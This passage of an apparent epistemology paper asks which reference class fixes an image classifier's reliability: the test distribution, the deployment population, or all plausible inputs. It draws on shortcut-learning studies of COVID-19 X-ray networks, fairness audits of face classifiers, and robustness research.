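DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had it too, and so did the original networks when the researchers counted Spanish scans as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them. They also took a positive X-ray and a negative one and swapped the small markers that show left and right. This changed the network's output much more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

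The same weakness appears in models that first learn from large amounts of data without task labels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a model already trained to represent medical images. They used the same two archives as DeGrave and colleagues but also kept the online archive's COVID-negative scans, so that they could test the classifier where knowing the archive didn't reveal the diagnosis. The classifier was 88.6 per cent accurate across both archives and got every NIH scan right. Within the online archive, it was 75.2 per cent accurate and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the patients who didn't have COVID-19. An analysis of PubMedCLIP found that it treated COVID-positive scans as similar because of writing on the images.

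Both percentages are class-balanced, meaning that Kauffmann and colleagues averaged the accuracy on COVID-19 cases with the accuracy on other cases, as if half of all patients had the disease. Even the headline figure therefore describes a reweighted test set rather than the distribution the test cases came from.

In another experiment, they used CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to sort photographs into eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent when a logo was added to each photograph, because CLIP had been using logos to recognize garbage trucks. They also tested a system that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a product's photograph with photographs of good ones. It missed 4 per cent of defects, but 26 per cent of the same defects in the same products after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. The system had relied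 on fine-grained visual noise that the better method removed, so even the choice of image-resizing software is part of the reference class.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built the comparison into a benchmark. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and had networks classify each item as one of ten types. Then they added a shortcut: a colored square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the item 95 per cent of the time. One test set of 5,000 images kept that rate, and another of 5,000 assigned the shortcut at random, so that it matched one time in ten. As they made the shortcut stronger, accuracy rose on the first test set and fell on the second.

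Hoeffding's inequality gives each of these accuracies a margin of about 1.9 points. Both sets are held out, and each comes from a distribution that the researchers specified precisely and in advance. The proposal was attractive because it picked out a definite range, but here "the test distribution" could refer to either distribution.

The choice between test distributions affects what counts as an improvement. Dembinsky and colleagues gave the networks extra training on images with everything except the clothing removed. Where the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly matched background, this made the networks rely more on the clothing and do better when the shortcut was random. But these networks often did no better, or did worse, on the test set that kept the shortcut. If reliability is defined by that test set, a network can become less reliable by relying more on the clothing.

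### Who chooses the test set

Developers choose what goes into a test set, which gives them some control over whether their classifier counts as reliable. Durán raises this problem when he discusses the network that sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its makers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people whom the police wanted or courts had convicted. Durán misreads the network's AUC of 0.954 as meaning that it labeled about 95 per cent of faces correctly, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

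To show that the score wasn't a result of overfitting, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, retrained the network and found that its average accuracy fell to 48 per cent. This is good evidence that the network hadn't just memorized photographs, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. Suppose the two groups of photographs had come from sources that compressed their files differently, and the network had learned to detect the compression. Random labels would have destroyed the connection between compression and label, so accuracy would have fallen to chance in that case too. Durán says that Wu and Zhang also dealt with differences in lighting, angle, exposure and clothing, but this helps only with the differences they thought of.

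Durán argues that predictive accuracy "can be manufactured", either by selecting the data or by adjusting settings such as the number of layers in the network. A defender of the test distribution can reply that adjusting the settings until the test score looks good uses the test set to choose the classifier, so the guarantee no longer applies. Selecting the data is harder to rule out, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for a random sample of any collection, however strange. In the experiment with five groups of patients, Zech and colleagues raised the test AUC from 0.739 to 0.899 just by changing how many of the pneumonia patients came from each hospital.

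The composition of the test set matters for the faces too. About 39 per cent of them belonged to the "criminal" group. Suppose, for illustration, that the network is right about 90 per cent of the people in each group. Then about 85 per cent of the test faces it labels "criminal" are in that group. In a crowd where one person in 100 has a conviction, only about 8 per cent of the people it labels "criminal" would have one, although its accuracy is still 90 per cent. A guard watching that crowd who believes the label "criminal" would nearly always be wrong, even though he would usually be right if he believed it about the test photographs.

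Durán can explain what has gone wrong in such cases because he treats accuracy as one indicator of reliability among several. On his view, a manufactured score is misleading evidence of reliability. Someone who *defines* reliability as accuracy on the test distribution can't give this explanation. On that definition, if the builders sampled their own collection fairly, the classifier is as reliable as its score suggests.

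This leads to strange verdicts about justification. Suppose two companies happen to produce identical networks but test them on different collections, and one network scores 95 per cent and the other 70. Two radiologists in the same department, one using each network, enter the same scan, get the same output and believe it. The proposal implies that one of them may be justified and the other not, because of a difference in test collections that had no effect on either belief. Reliabilists accept that justification can depend on facts the believer doesn't know, but they need not accept that it depends on this one.

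Honest developers face the same difficulty, since there are usually several reasonable test sets. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested one COVID-19 model on two collections of X-rays from the same institution, with 9,860 and 5,893 patients. The collection periods overlapped by almost a year. The model had an AUC of 0.76 on held-out patients from the collection used to train it and 0.67 on the other, so naming the institution isn't enough to determine a single performance figure.

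The proposal will also count almost every released classifier as reliable, because companies tend to release the classifiers that pass their tests and keep working on the ones that don't. This reliability isn't quite trivial, since a passing classifier can still give false outputs and the network with random labels failed. But a doctor deciding whether to believe a commercial product would learn very little from being told that it is reliable in this sense.

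### Equal scores, different classifiers

The test distribution can also fail to separate classifiers that nobody would want to treat as equals. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem to prominence. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently elsewhere, and their test scores give no reason to prefer one over another.

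Two classifiers that choose between "disease" and "healthy" can each be 95 per cent accurate on *P* and still differ widely in accuracy on another distribution, *Q*. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Each is wrong on 5 per cent of the cases in *P*, so they disagree on at most 10 per cent of them. If *Q* consists entirely of cases on which they disagree, their accuracies on *Q* must add up to 100 per cent, so one could be 90 per cent accurate and the other 10 per cent. A larger test set from *P* would not reveal this difference.

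In Geirhos and colleagues' small example of stars and moons, rules based on shape and on position did equally well until someone moved the shapes. It was at least predictable which rule the network would learn there, but with underspecification the result may depend on chance. Training usually starts from random settings and presents the examples in random order, so the same code and data can produce different classifiers on different runs. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and colleagues took this into account by training and auditing hundreds of models, all minor variations on one design.

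A reliabilist could respond that models which tie on the test set are equally reliable, and that users who believe them are equally justified. This response is consistent, and it is plausible as long as every future scan comes from *P*. But if some scans come from elsewhere, one group of users may be mostly right and the other mostly wrong, and reliabilism was originally appealing because it could distinguish between such people.

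Reliability still depends on a distribution if we treat the whole training procedure as the process and define its reliability as the average accuracy of the models it tends to produce. This average is 95 per cent on *P*. On *Q* it is 50 per cent if the procedure is equally likely to produce either of the two classifiers above.

### Rules for admissible test sets

Perhaps the proposal should be restricted so that only a good enough test set can determine a classifier's reliability. The obvious requirement is that the test set resemble the cases on which people will use the classifier. But that would make deployment the real standard, and the test set only a way to estimate performance there. Anyone who wants to treat the test distribution as a separate candidate has to specify which test sets are admissible without mentioning deployment.

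One option is to require that an independent body choose the test set before training begins, hold it back and allow each developer to use it once. This would stop developers from tailoring a test to a finished model, but the independent body could still make an honest mistake. It could have assembled the COVID-19 dataset from the two archives and held back a random tenth while following every rule, and a network that recognized which archive an image came from would still have passed.

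Another option is to require test data from a different source. All the drops in performance between hospitals were found this way, so the rule would clearly help. But outside sources differ. Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.717 at NIH and 0.756 in Indiana, and the rule doesn't determine which figure counts. Zech and colleagues also note that an outside score can be higher than the inside one, for instance if a doctor chose clear examples for the outside set. Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front, in new hospitals as well as old ones. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a network that uses it will do well on the outside test too. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from detecting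 the disease.

A more direct rule would exclude test sets that contain shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a way to check for them. The researchers built "detectives", models that each pick up one specific feature, such as an image's sharpness or contrast, and had each detective try to separate the COVID-positive scans in a dataset from the negative ones. If a detective succeeds, its feature predicts the label, and a classifier could exploit it. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had compiled. When Dembinsky and colleagues assign the shortcut at random, they similarly ensure that it doesn't predict the label.

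This suggests a rule that doesn't mention deployment, namely that a test set is admissible only if no feature irrelevant to the task predicts the label. The rule would exclude the COVID-19 dataset with the two archives and the lopsided groups of pneumonia patients, which is more than the procedural rules exclude. It is the best version of the proposal, but the word "irrelevant" is a problem.

Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain into the chest. Drains are therefore common in X-rays of these patients, and a network may learn to look for them. Doctors use drains this way in many hospitals, so the link isn't an accident of how the data were collected. But hospitals want the network to find untreated patients, so it shouldn't rely on drains. If a historian wanted to count past cases in an archive, a drain would be good evidence.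 Whether the drain is irrelevant thus depends on what people will use the network for.

Counting a feature as relevant only if it is part of the disease would not avoid this problem, because classifiers have to work from signs rather than the disease itself. Pneumonia often causes a pale patch on an X-ray, for example, but so do other conditions. The patch is a better sign than a metal marker, seemingly because it occurs with pneumonia in many more circumstances, but deciding which circumstances matter again requires choosing a range.

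Even with an agreed list of irrelevant features, the rule would only exclude some distributions, without selecting one from the rest. A test set of textbook pneumonia cases and one of faint, early cases could both be free of shortcuts, and a classifier that does read the lungs might get 97 per cent of the first right and 70 per cent of the second. To decide how common faint cases should be, one needs a population of patients, and the most natural choice is the patients whose scans the classifier will be used to read.

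## The deployment population as the reference class

A reliabilist could instead say that a classifier's reliability is its accuracy on the cases people use it for after release. Many reliabilists would find this the obvious choice, because those are the cases in which people form beliefs based on its output. A radiologist uses the classifier to form a belief about her current patient, so its accuracy on the archived scans used to test it matters only as evidence of its accuracy on patients like that one.

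Using the deployment population as the reference class avoids several odd results of using the test distribution. If two radiologists in one department use identical networks that came with different test scores, the networks now count as equally reliable. Builders can no longer make a classifier more reliable by picking easier test cases. A COVID-19 detector does not count as more reliable because it recognizes which archive an image came from. The drawback is that a test score no longer establishes reliability, so someone has to measure the classifier's accuracy on the deployment population.

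"The cases people use it for" could mean the cases the classifier has been given, the cases it would usually be given, or the cases it is meant for. Its reliability can differ greatly across the three.

### The cases actually met

On the frequency reading, if radiologists have believed S on 10,000 scans and it was right on 9,500 of them, its reliability is 95 per cent.

If being reliable means having a good record, a new classifier can't be reliable, because it has no record yet. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, can't see how anyone could mean this by "reliable". A thermometer fresh off the assembly line may be perfectly reliable, and so may an atlas that nobody ever opens. The same seems true of a classifier that a hospital has just installed.

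Short records also bring back the single-case problem. After one scan, any classifier's record is either 100 per cent or 0 per cent correct. C, which is right 85 per cent of the time, has about a one in five chance of getting its first ten scans right (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197). If it does, it would count as perfectly reliable until its first mistake.

Longer records help, but Frise argues that a single belief can still make too much difference. Suppose the threshold is 85 per cent and C has been right about 84 of its first 99 scans. If C gets the next scan right, its record reaches 85 per cent and every belief based on its output is justified, but if it gets that scan wrong, none of them is. The hundredth belief would be justified simply because it was true, which is what reliabilism was supposed to avoid.

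### The cases it would usually meet

Alston thinks reliability is a propensity, like the elasticity of a rubber band that nobody has stretched. Durán shares this view but treats the choice between frequency and propensity as unproblematic for his purposes. That is reasonable for a busy classifier in a stable hospital, because its success rate over a long record will be close to its propensity. The difficulty with classifiers is specifying the range of cases over which to judge their reliability.

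Alston judges reliability over "situations of the sort we typically encounter", the wide range that Conee and Feldman borrowed. A thermometer is no less reliable because it would fail on the sun, and eyesight is no less reliable because a scientist could fool it by stimulating someone's brain. Alston also wants the cases to vary enough to rule out other explanations of a good result. A fair test of arithmetic includes problems of different difficulty.

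Both requirements are easy to meet for eyesight, because ordinary life supplies plenty of variety, but they conflict for S. If we varied the scanner independently of the diagnosis to test whether S can detect disease, S would score 50 per cent. But where staff send suspected cases to scanner A, the tag on a typical scan agrees with the diagnosis, and S scores 95 per cent. The varied test exposes the shortcut but uses a mix of scans that this hospital doesn't have, whereas testing on the hospital's typical scans lets the shortcut count as reliable.

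It is also unclear who "we" are. Alston is writing about human beings, who have similar eyes and live in the same daylight, but people who use the same classifier may work in hospitals that have little in common. Alston admits that the line between typical and atypical is vague and can move as technology and culture change, but he thinks this is the right amount of sloppiness for the concept. That seems reasonable for eyesight, where moving the line slightly hardly affects how often people are misled. With S, moving the line to include one more hospital could lower its reliability from 95 per cent most of the way to 50.

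### Normal cases and intended cases

Perhaps we should ask what the process is for. Graham (2023) takes this approach to warrant in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*. He uses "warrant" for a property that puts a belief on a good route to truth and knowledge. Roughly, a belief has warrant if the process that produced it is working normally, has the function of forming true beliefs, and does so reliably in normal conditions. He defends a similar view of justification in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012).

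The function of hearts is pumping blood, not making noise, because pumping blood explains why there are still hearts. "Normal" conditions here are the circumstances in which hearts pumped blood, along with relevantly similar ones, whether or not they are common.

This view has the advantage of allowing several grades of warrant. A belief has the lowest grade if its process works normally and would be reliable in normal conditions, even if the believer is outside those conditions, such as in a vat where a computer feeds her false experiences. A higher grade requires that she actually be in normal conditions. So if a radiologist moves to a hospital where her usual classifier does badly, a follower of Graham could say that her beliefs lose only some of their warrant. Two people who disagree about whether she is justified may have different grades in mind. But both grades depend on what the normal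 conditions are.

For a classifier, the relevant history seems to be its training. Graham accepts that trial-and-error learning can create functions, because it keeps what works. Training is similar in that it repeatedly adjusts a network's settings to reduce its errors. Normal conditions would then be conditions like those in the training data.

This gives the wrong result for S. In training, S got its right answers by reading the tag. Graham says that a process functions normally when it works in the way that produced its past successes, so S functions normally when it reads the tag and ignores the lungs, and its normal conditions are hospitals that send suspected cases to scanner A. He also argues that a process with this kind of function must succeed often enough in normal conditions, since otherwise it would never have acquired the function. The argument supports the reliability of eyes,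 but applied to classifiers it implies that nearly every network whose training went well is reliable in its normal conditions, which comes close to trivial reliability.

Training data can also leave out cases that anyone would call normal. A stop sign with some tape on it is ordinary, but a sign classifier may misclassify it because its training data may include none. If a face classifier is trained almost entirely on photographs of white men, its failures on other people don't make their faces abnormal. We count such gaps as flaws in the data, so we must have some idea of the normal range that doesn't come from the data.

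The designers' intentions might supply the reference class. In *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*, Graham distinguishes functions that depend on a history of success from those that designers have in mind, such as a belt's function of holding up trousers. For designed functions, he notes in the 2023 chapter, the intended circumstances can be specified independently of the purpose and the design. This avoids the near-trivial result, because a company can intend its classifier to work in every hospital and fail to achieve that. It also covers the stop sign, since the designers surely wanted the classifier to read it.

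But the range designers intend can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose the makers of C meant it for every chest X-ray in the world, including those of horses, on which it is useless. If veterinary scans are common enough, C is unreliable over its intended range, yet this seems irrelevant to a radiologist who reads only human scans. Or suppose they built it for a single ward and it works just as well across the country. It would be strange if doctors elsewhere were unjustified in believing its outputs only because its makers didn't expect it to work there.

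Users have purposes too. Graham mentions someone who props a door open with a stapler, which gives the stapler a function on that occasion that its designer never considered. Similarly, a hospital might buy a pneumonia classifier and use it only to decide which scans to open first. If intentions determine the range, we still have to say whose intentions count.

### One deployment, many populations

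Even if we know exactly where people use a classifier, its deployment population isn't a single class. Suppose a hospital network uses S at two sites. The large hospital has 90 per cent of the patients, and there the tag agrees with the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.95). The small hospital has the other 10 per cent and assigns scanners at random (*p* = 0.50). Across the network, the accuracy of S is

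0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.855 + 0.050 = 0.905

For 1,000 patients, the numbers are:

| Cases counted | Patients | S is right about | Accuracy of S | Accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1,000 | 905 | 90.5% | 85% |
| Large hospital | 900 | 855 | 95% | 85% |
| Small hospital | 100 | 50 | 50% | 85% |

A manager who must install one classifier at both sites, and cares only about the total number of mistakes, should choose S. But if the threshold for justification is 90 per cent, the network figure also makes a radiologist at the small hospital justified in believing the classifier when it reports "disease", although she would do as well by tossing a coin.

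The 50 per cent figure seems much more relevant to the radiologist's patient. S does well at the large hospital because of how staff there assign scanners, and staff at the small hospital don't assign them that way. Suppose the large hospital grew to have 99 per cent of the network's patients. The network figure would rise to 94.55 per cent, so by that measure her belief would come from a more reliable process, even though nothing had changed at her hospital. It is hard to see why the other hospital's growth should make her belief better justified.

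That is a good reason to reject the network figure in this case, but it doesn't provide a general rule. If we should always move to a smaller group when S's accuracy differs there, we can't stop at the small hospital. S is right about all the patients there whose tags agree with their diagnoses and wrong about all the others, so the same reasoning leads back to the single case problem. The network figure is also sometimes relevant. A radiologist who reads scans from both sites in a central office, and believes S about all of them, will be right 90.5 per cent of the time.

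Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking*, raises the same difficulty for the idea that when a doctor and a model disagree, the doctor should follow whichever is more reliable. We could compare their reliability across the whole population, in the local community, among a protected group of patients or among people with a particular disease. The answer may change with the level, and Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one. For example, a doctor who is right 88 per cent of the time at both hospitals is less reliable than S across the network but far more reliable at the small hospital. Hatherley may be a little too pessimistic, since we can sometimes rule out a level, as with the network figure for the small hospital's patient, though several others remain.

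In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six African and European countries. IBM's system was 87.9 per cent accurate overall, but 99.7 per cent accurate for lighter-skinned men and 65.3 per cent accurate for darker-skinned women. The overall figure depends on how many people from each group were included, and the researchers chose the countries to balance skin types, not to match any product's users. An appeal to normal cases doesn't help here, because all of these faces are normal.

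Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second audit in 2019, after the companies had updated their systems. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. But systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the 2018 study hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, respectively. The updated products kept their names, but their accuracies differed considerably between the two audits.

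### Populations and classifiers that change

Deployment populations change too, and Hatherley gives several examples. A hospital may replace the software that stores its records, so the same facts reach the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the neighborhood and bring different patterns of disease. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, and many more people then ask their doctors about it.

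Sometimes the classifier itself causes the change, which Grote and colleagues call performativity. Suppose staff notice that S classifies every scan from scanner A as diseased, and start sending healthy patients to scanner B to avoid alarming them. The tag would then match the diagnosis more often, and S would become more accurate. If staff instead sent patients to whichever scanner was free, S would become less accurate. Either way, nobody could have specified the deployment population without knowing how people would respond to S.

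A reliabilist therefore has to say which period counts. Suppose the large hospital keeps its old routine for nine months and then begins assigning scanners at random, with the same number of scans each month. Over the ten months, S classifies 90.5 per cent of its scans there correctly, the same as its accuracy across the two hospitals. In the tenth month, it classifies only 50 per cent correctly.

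Frise compares several rules for choosing the period. One counts everything the process has produced so far. Under this rule, with a threshold of 80 per cent, S would count as reliable until some point in the fourteenth month, more than four months after it had become no better than a coin flip. A stricter rule requires the record to be good enough at every point from first use onward, including in the future. S would then be unreliable from the start, and a doctor's belief in the first month would be unjustified because of a later, unforeseen change in scanner policy.

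Counting only results from around the time of the belief seems to suit classifiers better. Frise objects that fluctuations too small to notice could then keep switching a process between reliable and unreliable. At a clinic that reads 40 scans a week, C's weekly score will often be five points above or below 85 by chance. A reliabilist can avoid this by combining the rule with Alston's reading and asking how often C would be right if present conditions continued. That seems the best answer to the problem of time, but the reliabilist still has to specify the present conditions, including whether they cover one hospital or two.

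Updates raise a further problem because they change the classifier while the population stays the same. Hatherley describes systems that developers retrain occasionally, regularly or continuously, sometimes with separate local data for each hospital. A doctor could then enter the same information at two hospitals, or at one hospital before and after an update, and get different diagnoses from what looks like one product. New training data can also make a model less accurate, overall or for the group it already served worst. Even a better model can lead to worse decisions for a while, because users have to relearn when to rely on it. If the process includes the user, such an update would make the process temporarily less reliable.

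Despite its name, Weatherson's *The Temporal Generality Problem* (2012) discusses a different problem. He points out that one belief can be the end of several overlapping processes of different lengths. If he travels from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York, his last step completes both the walk from the subway and the whole journey. He may be good at finding his way around Manhattan but bad at getting to the airport on time. Whether he arrived by a reliable process depends on where we say the process began.

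At the large hospital, the radiologist's belief completes both a short process, which started when she looked at the screen, and a longer one, which started when a nurse suspected disease and chose scanner A. The longer process in effect passes on the nurse's suspicion through the tag. At the small hospital, the longer process starts with a random assignment instead. S does the same thing in both places, but the longer processes differ, so a reliabilist who counted them could treat the 95 and 50 per cent figures as belonging to two types of process without having to choose between populations.

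But she would need to explain why the process starts with the nurse. Alston thinks a belief-forming process takes place inside the believer's mind, because reliabilism is about how people form beliefs from what they are given. On his view, the nurse's decision is part of the environment, so the problem of choosing a population returns. Weatherson doubts that there is a good general way to say which of the overlapping processes matters.

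### Intended-use statements

Regulators have a practical way of fixing a population. A company selling a medical device states its intended use, which usually covers what the device does, who should use it and for which patients. In draft guidance on AI-enabled device software from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that companies test their devices on data that represent the intended patients and report results for subgroups. Hatherley discusses a similar but less formal practice, in which developers publish "model cards" that show how a model performs across the conditions and groups relevant to its intended uses.

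Suppose that, according to its statement, S helps doctors detect disease on chest X-rays of adults. This excludes horses and children but includes both hospitals in the network. Statements like this specify which kinds of cases count but not their relative frequencies, so they don't determine how much weight each hospital should get. Testing on representative data determines the weights only after someone has decided what the data should represent. Reporting subgroups separately is good practice, but it produces several figures without selecting one.

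A reliabilist might still use the statement, perhaps with frequencies added. This rule would fairly well satisfy part of what Conee and Feldman mean by "principled", since it applies to every device that has a statement, and companies write the statement before doctors form their beliefs. Some vagueness about who counts as an intended patient would be acceptable. But companies can write or revise the statement after seeing their own test results. A company whose classifier fails on children can limit it to adults. This is honest labeling, and users can easily check a patient's age, but it also gives the company some control over whether its product counts as reliable.

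The verdicts are harder to defend. Suppose C works as well on 17-year-olds as on adults. A doctor who believes C's output about a patient the day before her eighteenth birthday is outside the stated range, but two days later he is inside it. If the company got the age limit lowered to 16, beliefs like his first one would fall inside the range without any change in the scans, the network or his reasoning. Changing the stated age limit doesn't seem to affect how well justified his belief is, so the rule falls short of Conee and Feldman's demand for defensible verdicts.

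It also matters why the regulator accepted the age limit. If C does worse on children, its accuracy on children explains the limit, so we needed a way to measure reliability before we had the statement. If nobody has tested C on children, the limit reflects a lack of evidence, and a theory that relies on it starts to resemble the evidentialism that Conee and Feldman warn about. An intended-use statement is therefore better understood as a convention. It gives companies and hospitals a shared population for comparing products and makes it clearer who is responsible when someone uses a product outside that population, but a company's choice of population doesn't determine whether a doctor's belief is justified.

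## All plausible inputs as the reference class

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can count as reliable on both the test distribution and the deployment population. Suppose staff send suspected cases to scanner A, both in the hospital that supplied the test scans and in every hospital that uses the classifier. S, which reads only the scanner tag, then counts as reliable by either standard. A reliabilist who finds this unacceptable could widen the reference class to every input that the classifier could plausibly receive, whether or not it ever does.

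A wide range reveals S's reliance on the tag because it includes scans on which the tag and the diagnosis disagree, and S gets all of those wrong. C, which reads the lungs, is as accurate on those scans as on any others. The wide range also has the advantage of staying the same when one hospital grows or a company lowers an age limit.

### Transglobal reliabilism

Epistemologists have defended very wide ranges for reasons unrelated to classifiers. In *Transglobal Reliabilism*, Henderson and Horgan (2006) proposed that a justified belief must come from a process that is reliable across a wide range of "global environments". These are, roughly, ways the whole world could be in which people might still have experiences like ours.

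Their best-known examples take place in a region full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts. The fakes come in many colors, but every yellow building there happens to be a real barn. Athena has learned from long experience to recognize barns by the usual signs, so she seems justified even though she is often wrong in this region. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes that every yellow building is a barn. She is always right here, but her belief seems unjustified. Transglobal reliability fits both judgments, since Athena's method would work in a wide range of environments and Fortuna's wouldn't.

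Fortuna and S each rely on a superficial feature that happens to go with the right answer nearby, so anyone who thinks Fortuna is unjustified has some reason to think the same of a radiologist who believes S.

Graham replied that perception often fails Henderson and Horgan's test. Some birds recognize a mate just by the color of its beak, which works in their own habitat but would fail in many others. Graham doesn't think this makes their perception defective. He concludes that transglobal reliability is good to have but not required for justification. The process must be reliable by more than luck, and Fortuna's is reliable only by luck.

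This reply makes it harder to use a wide range of inputs to argue that S is unreliable. A beak's color is much like a scanner tag, and S's success at the first hospital isn't luck either. Training made S rely on the tag because doing so kept giving right answers. If the bird's perception is good enough without working everywhere, failures at other hospitals don't show that S is unreliable at the first one.

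### Buijsman's argument

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose 2023 work Grote and colleagues discuss, used classifiers to argue that wide ranges are a mistake for every kind of belief. He imagines a user who sees only a classifier's output, not the picture itself, and believes it. His argument goes as follows:

1. Over all possible inputs, almost every classifier is unreliable.
2. Some people who believe what a classifier reports are justified.
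3. So if reliabilism is true, reliability must be measured over a smaller range than all possible inputs.

The argument assumes that the process is simply "believing this classifier". Someone could instead keep the wide range of inputs and narrow the process type, though Buijsman thinks this fails.

A skeptic could deny premise 2 by arguing that the user is justified only because she has heard that the system passed its tests, not because the system is reliable. But then she is reasoning from the test results to the case in front of her, and a reliabilist still has to say in which cases that reasoning must succeed. Buijsman supports the premise by pointing to classifiers that do better than people within a limited domain. For example, a simple model can estimate house prices better than people can for the kinds of houses it was trained on, but worse for other kinds. It would be odd if nobody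 could ever be justified in believing its estimates for the kinds it was trained on.

If "possible" is taken literally, Premise 1 follows almost from arithmetic alone. Suppose a classifier for handwritten digits takes grids of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ such grids, or about 10²³⁶, and nearly all of them look like static. If the classifier must answer with a digit, a user who believes an answer such as "this is a 7" will nearly always be wrong, however well the classifier is built. The premise is less secure for classifiers that can decline to answer, or for those with a label like "not spam", which is arguably true of random characters.

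However, this doesn't tell us much about the classifier, since nobody will use it to classify static. The premise is more interesting if it also holds for inputs someone might encounter.

### Strange poses and altered pictures

Buijsman's main evidence about realistic pictures comes from an experiment with Inception-v3, an older Google network that chooses among 1,000 labels. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models to make pictures of 30 objects against a plain background. Twenty were vehicles and the rest were other things found on streets, such as traffic lights. When the objects stood upright at ordinary distances, the network labelled about 83 per cent of the pictures correctly, slightly better than its 77 per cent on the photographs normally used to test it.

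Alcorn and colleagues then chose each object's position and its three angles of rotation at random, with every value in the allowed range equally likely. For the median object, the network labeled only 3.09 per cent of these pictures correctly, hence the often-repeated figure that it misclassified 97 per cent of poses. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change a correct label to a wrong one. Two other networks trained on the same photographs also misclassified more than 99 per cent of the poses that the first network got wrong. They also found real photographs of objects in unusual poses, such as overturned vehicles, that the network mislabeled, so the errors were not only a quirk of the software.

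Buijsman also mentions adversarial inputs, which someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a model fail. After one such change, a network labeled a yellow bus as an ostrich. Unaltered photographs can cause similar mistakes. For example, a network labeled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana.

These results come from particular networks, mostly from the 2010s, and don't show how often a model released in 2026 would recognize an upside-down bus. They also don't show that Inception-v3 was unreliable over plausible inputs, because the 97 per cent figure depends on how often each pose appears in the sample. The sampling rule gives an upside-down bus in the distance the same weight as an upright one nearby. The network did best when objects were close to the camera, so choosing the distance at random also lowered its score.

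Suppose the classifier's accuracy is 3 per cent on random poses and 83 per cent on ordinary views. In a collection of plausible pictures where one in 100 shows a random pose and the rest show ordinary views, it is right about 82 per cent of the time. In a collection of plausible pictures where half show random poses, it is right about 43 per cent of the time.

Buijsman's first premise is well supported for possible inputs, but for plausible ones it depends on the model and on the mix of cases. His argument therefore rules out using all possible inputs as the reference class, but it does not rule out using only the plausible ones. Anyone who prefers the plausible inputs still has to say how common each kind is.

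### Averages and worst cases

A classifier's accuracy over a set of inputs depends on how the inputs are weighted. In the scanner-tag example, suppose that *p*, the probability that the tag agrees with the diagnosis, could plausibly take any value from 0 to 1. If all these values get equal weight, S's accuracy is the average value of *p*, or 50 per cent. C is still right 85 per cent of the time.

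Equal weights make a hospital where the tag agrees with the diagnosis 90 per cent of the time as likely as one where it agrees 10 per cent of the time. This is wrong if hospitals more often set aside a scanner for suspected cases than for healthy people. If we count only agreement rates from 0.5 to 1, still weighted equally, S's accuracy rises to 75 per cent. Henderson and Horgan face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They later accept that, because there are infinitely many possible environments, no quantity of them counts as "most".

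One way to avoid weights is to judge a classifier by its worst case. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe a family of training methods built on this idea, called distributionally robust optimization. The engineer specifies a set *Q* of distributions and looks for a model whose highest error rate on any of them is as low as possible. In terms of accuracy, the standard is

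worst-case accuracy of *f* over *Q* = the lowest value of *R*(*f*, *q*) for any *q* in *Q*

| Plausible values of *p* | Standard | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | Equal weights | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Worst case | 50% | 85% |
| 0 to 1 | Equal weights | 50% | 85% |
| 0 to 1 | Worst case | 0% | 85% |

C does so well in this table because only the tag's relation to the diagnosis varies. If *Q* also includes a distribution containing only scans that C gets wrong, such as some early cases with faint signs, C's worst-case accuracy is 0 per cent too. The same is true of any classifier that ever makes a mistake. Using the worst case over every possible mix of plausible scans therefore makes all such classifiers trivially unreliable, and the only way to avoid this is to restrict *Q*.

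Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a similar result about a different strict standard, on which a classifier must never change its label when a realistic picture changes only slightly. If a picture of a 2 can be turned into a 7 in slight steps, with every picture along the way still realistic, then a classifier that meets the standard and labels the first picture "2" must give the same label to each picture after it, including the 7. So if all realistic pictures are connected in this way, and "slightly" means less than some fixed distance, only a classifier that gives every realistic picture the same label can meet the standard.

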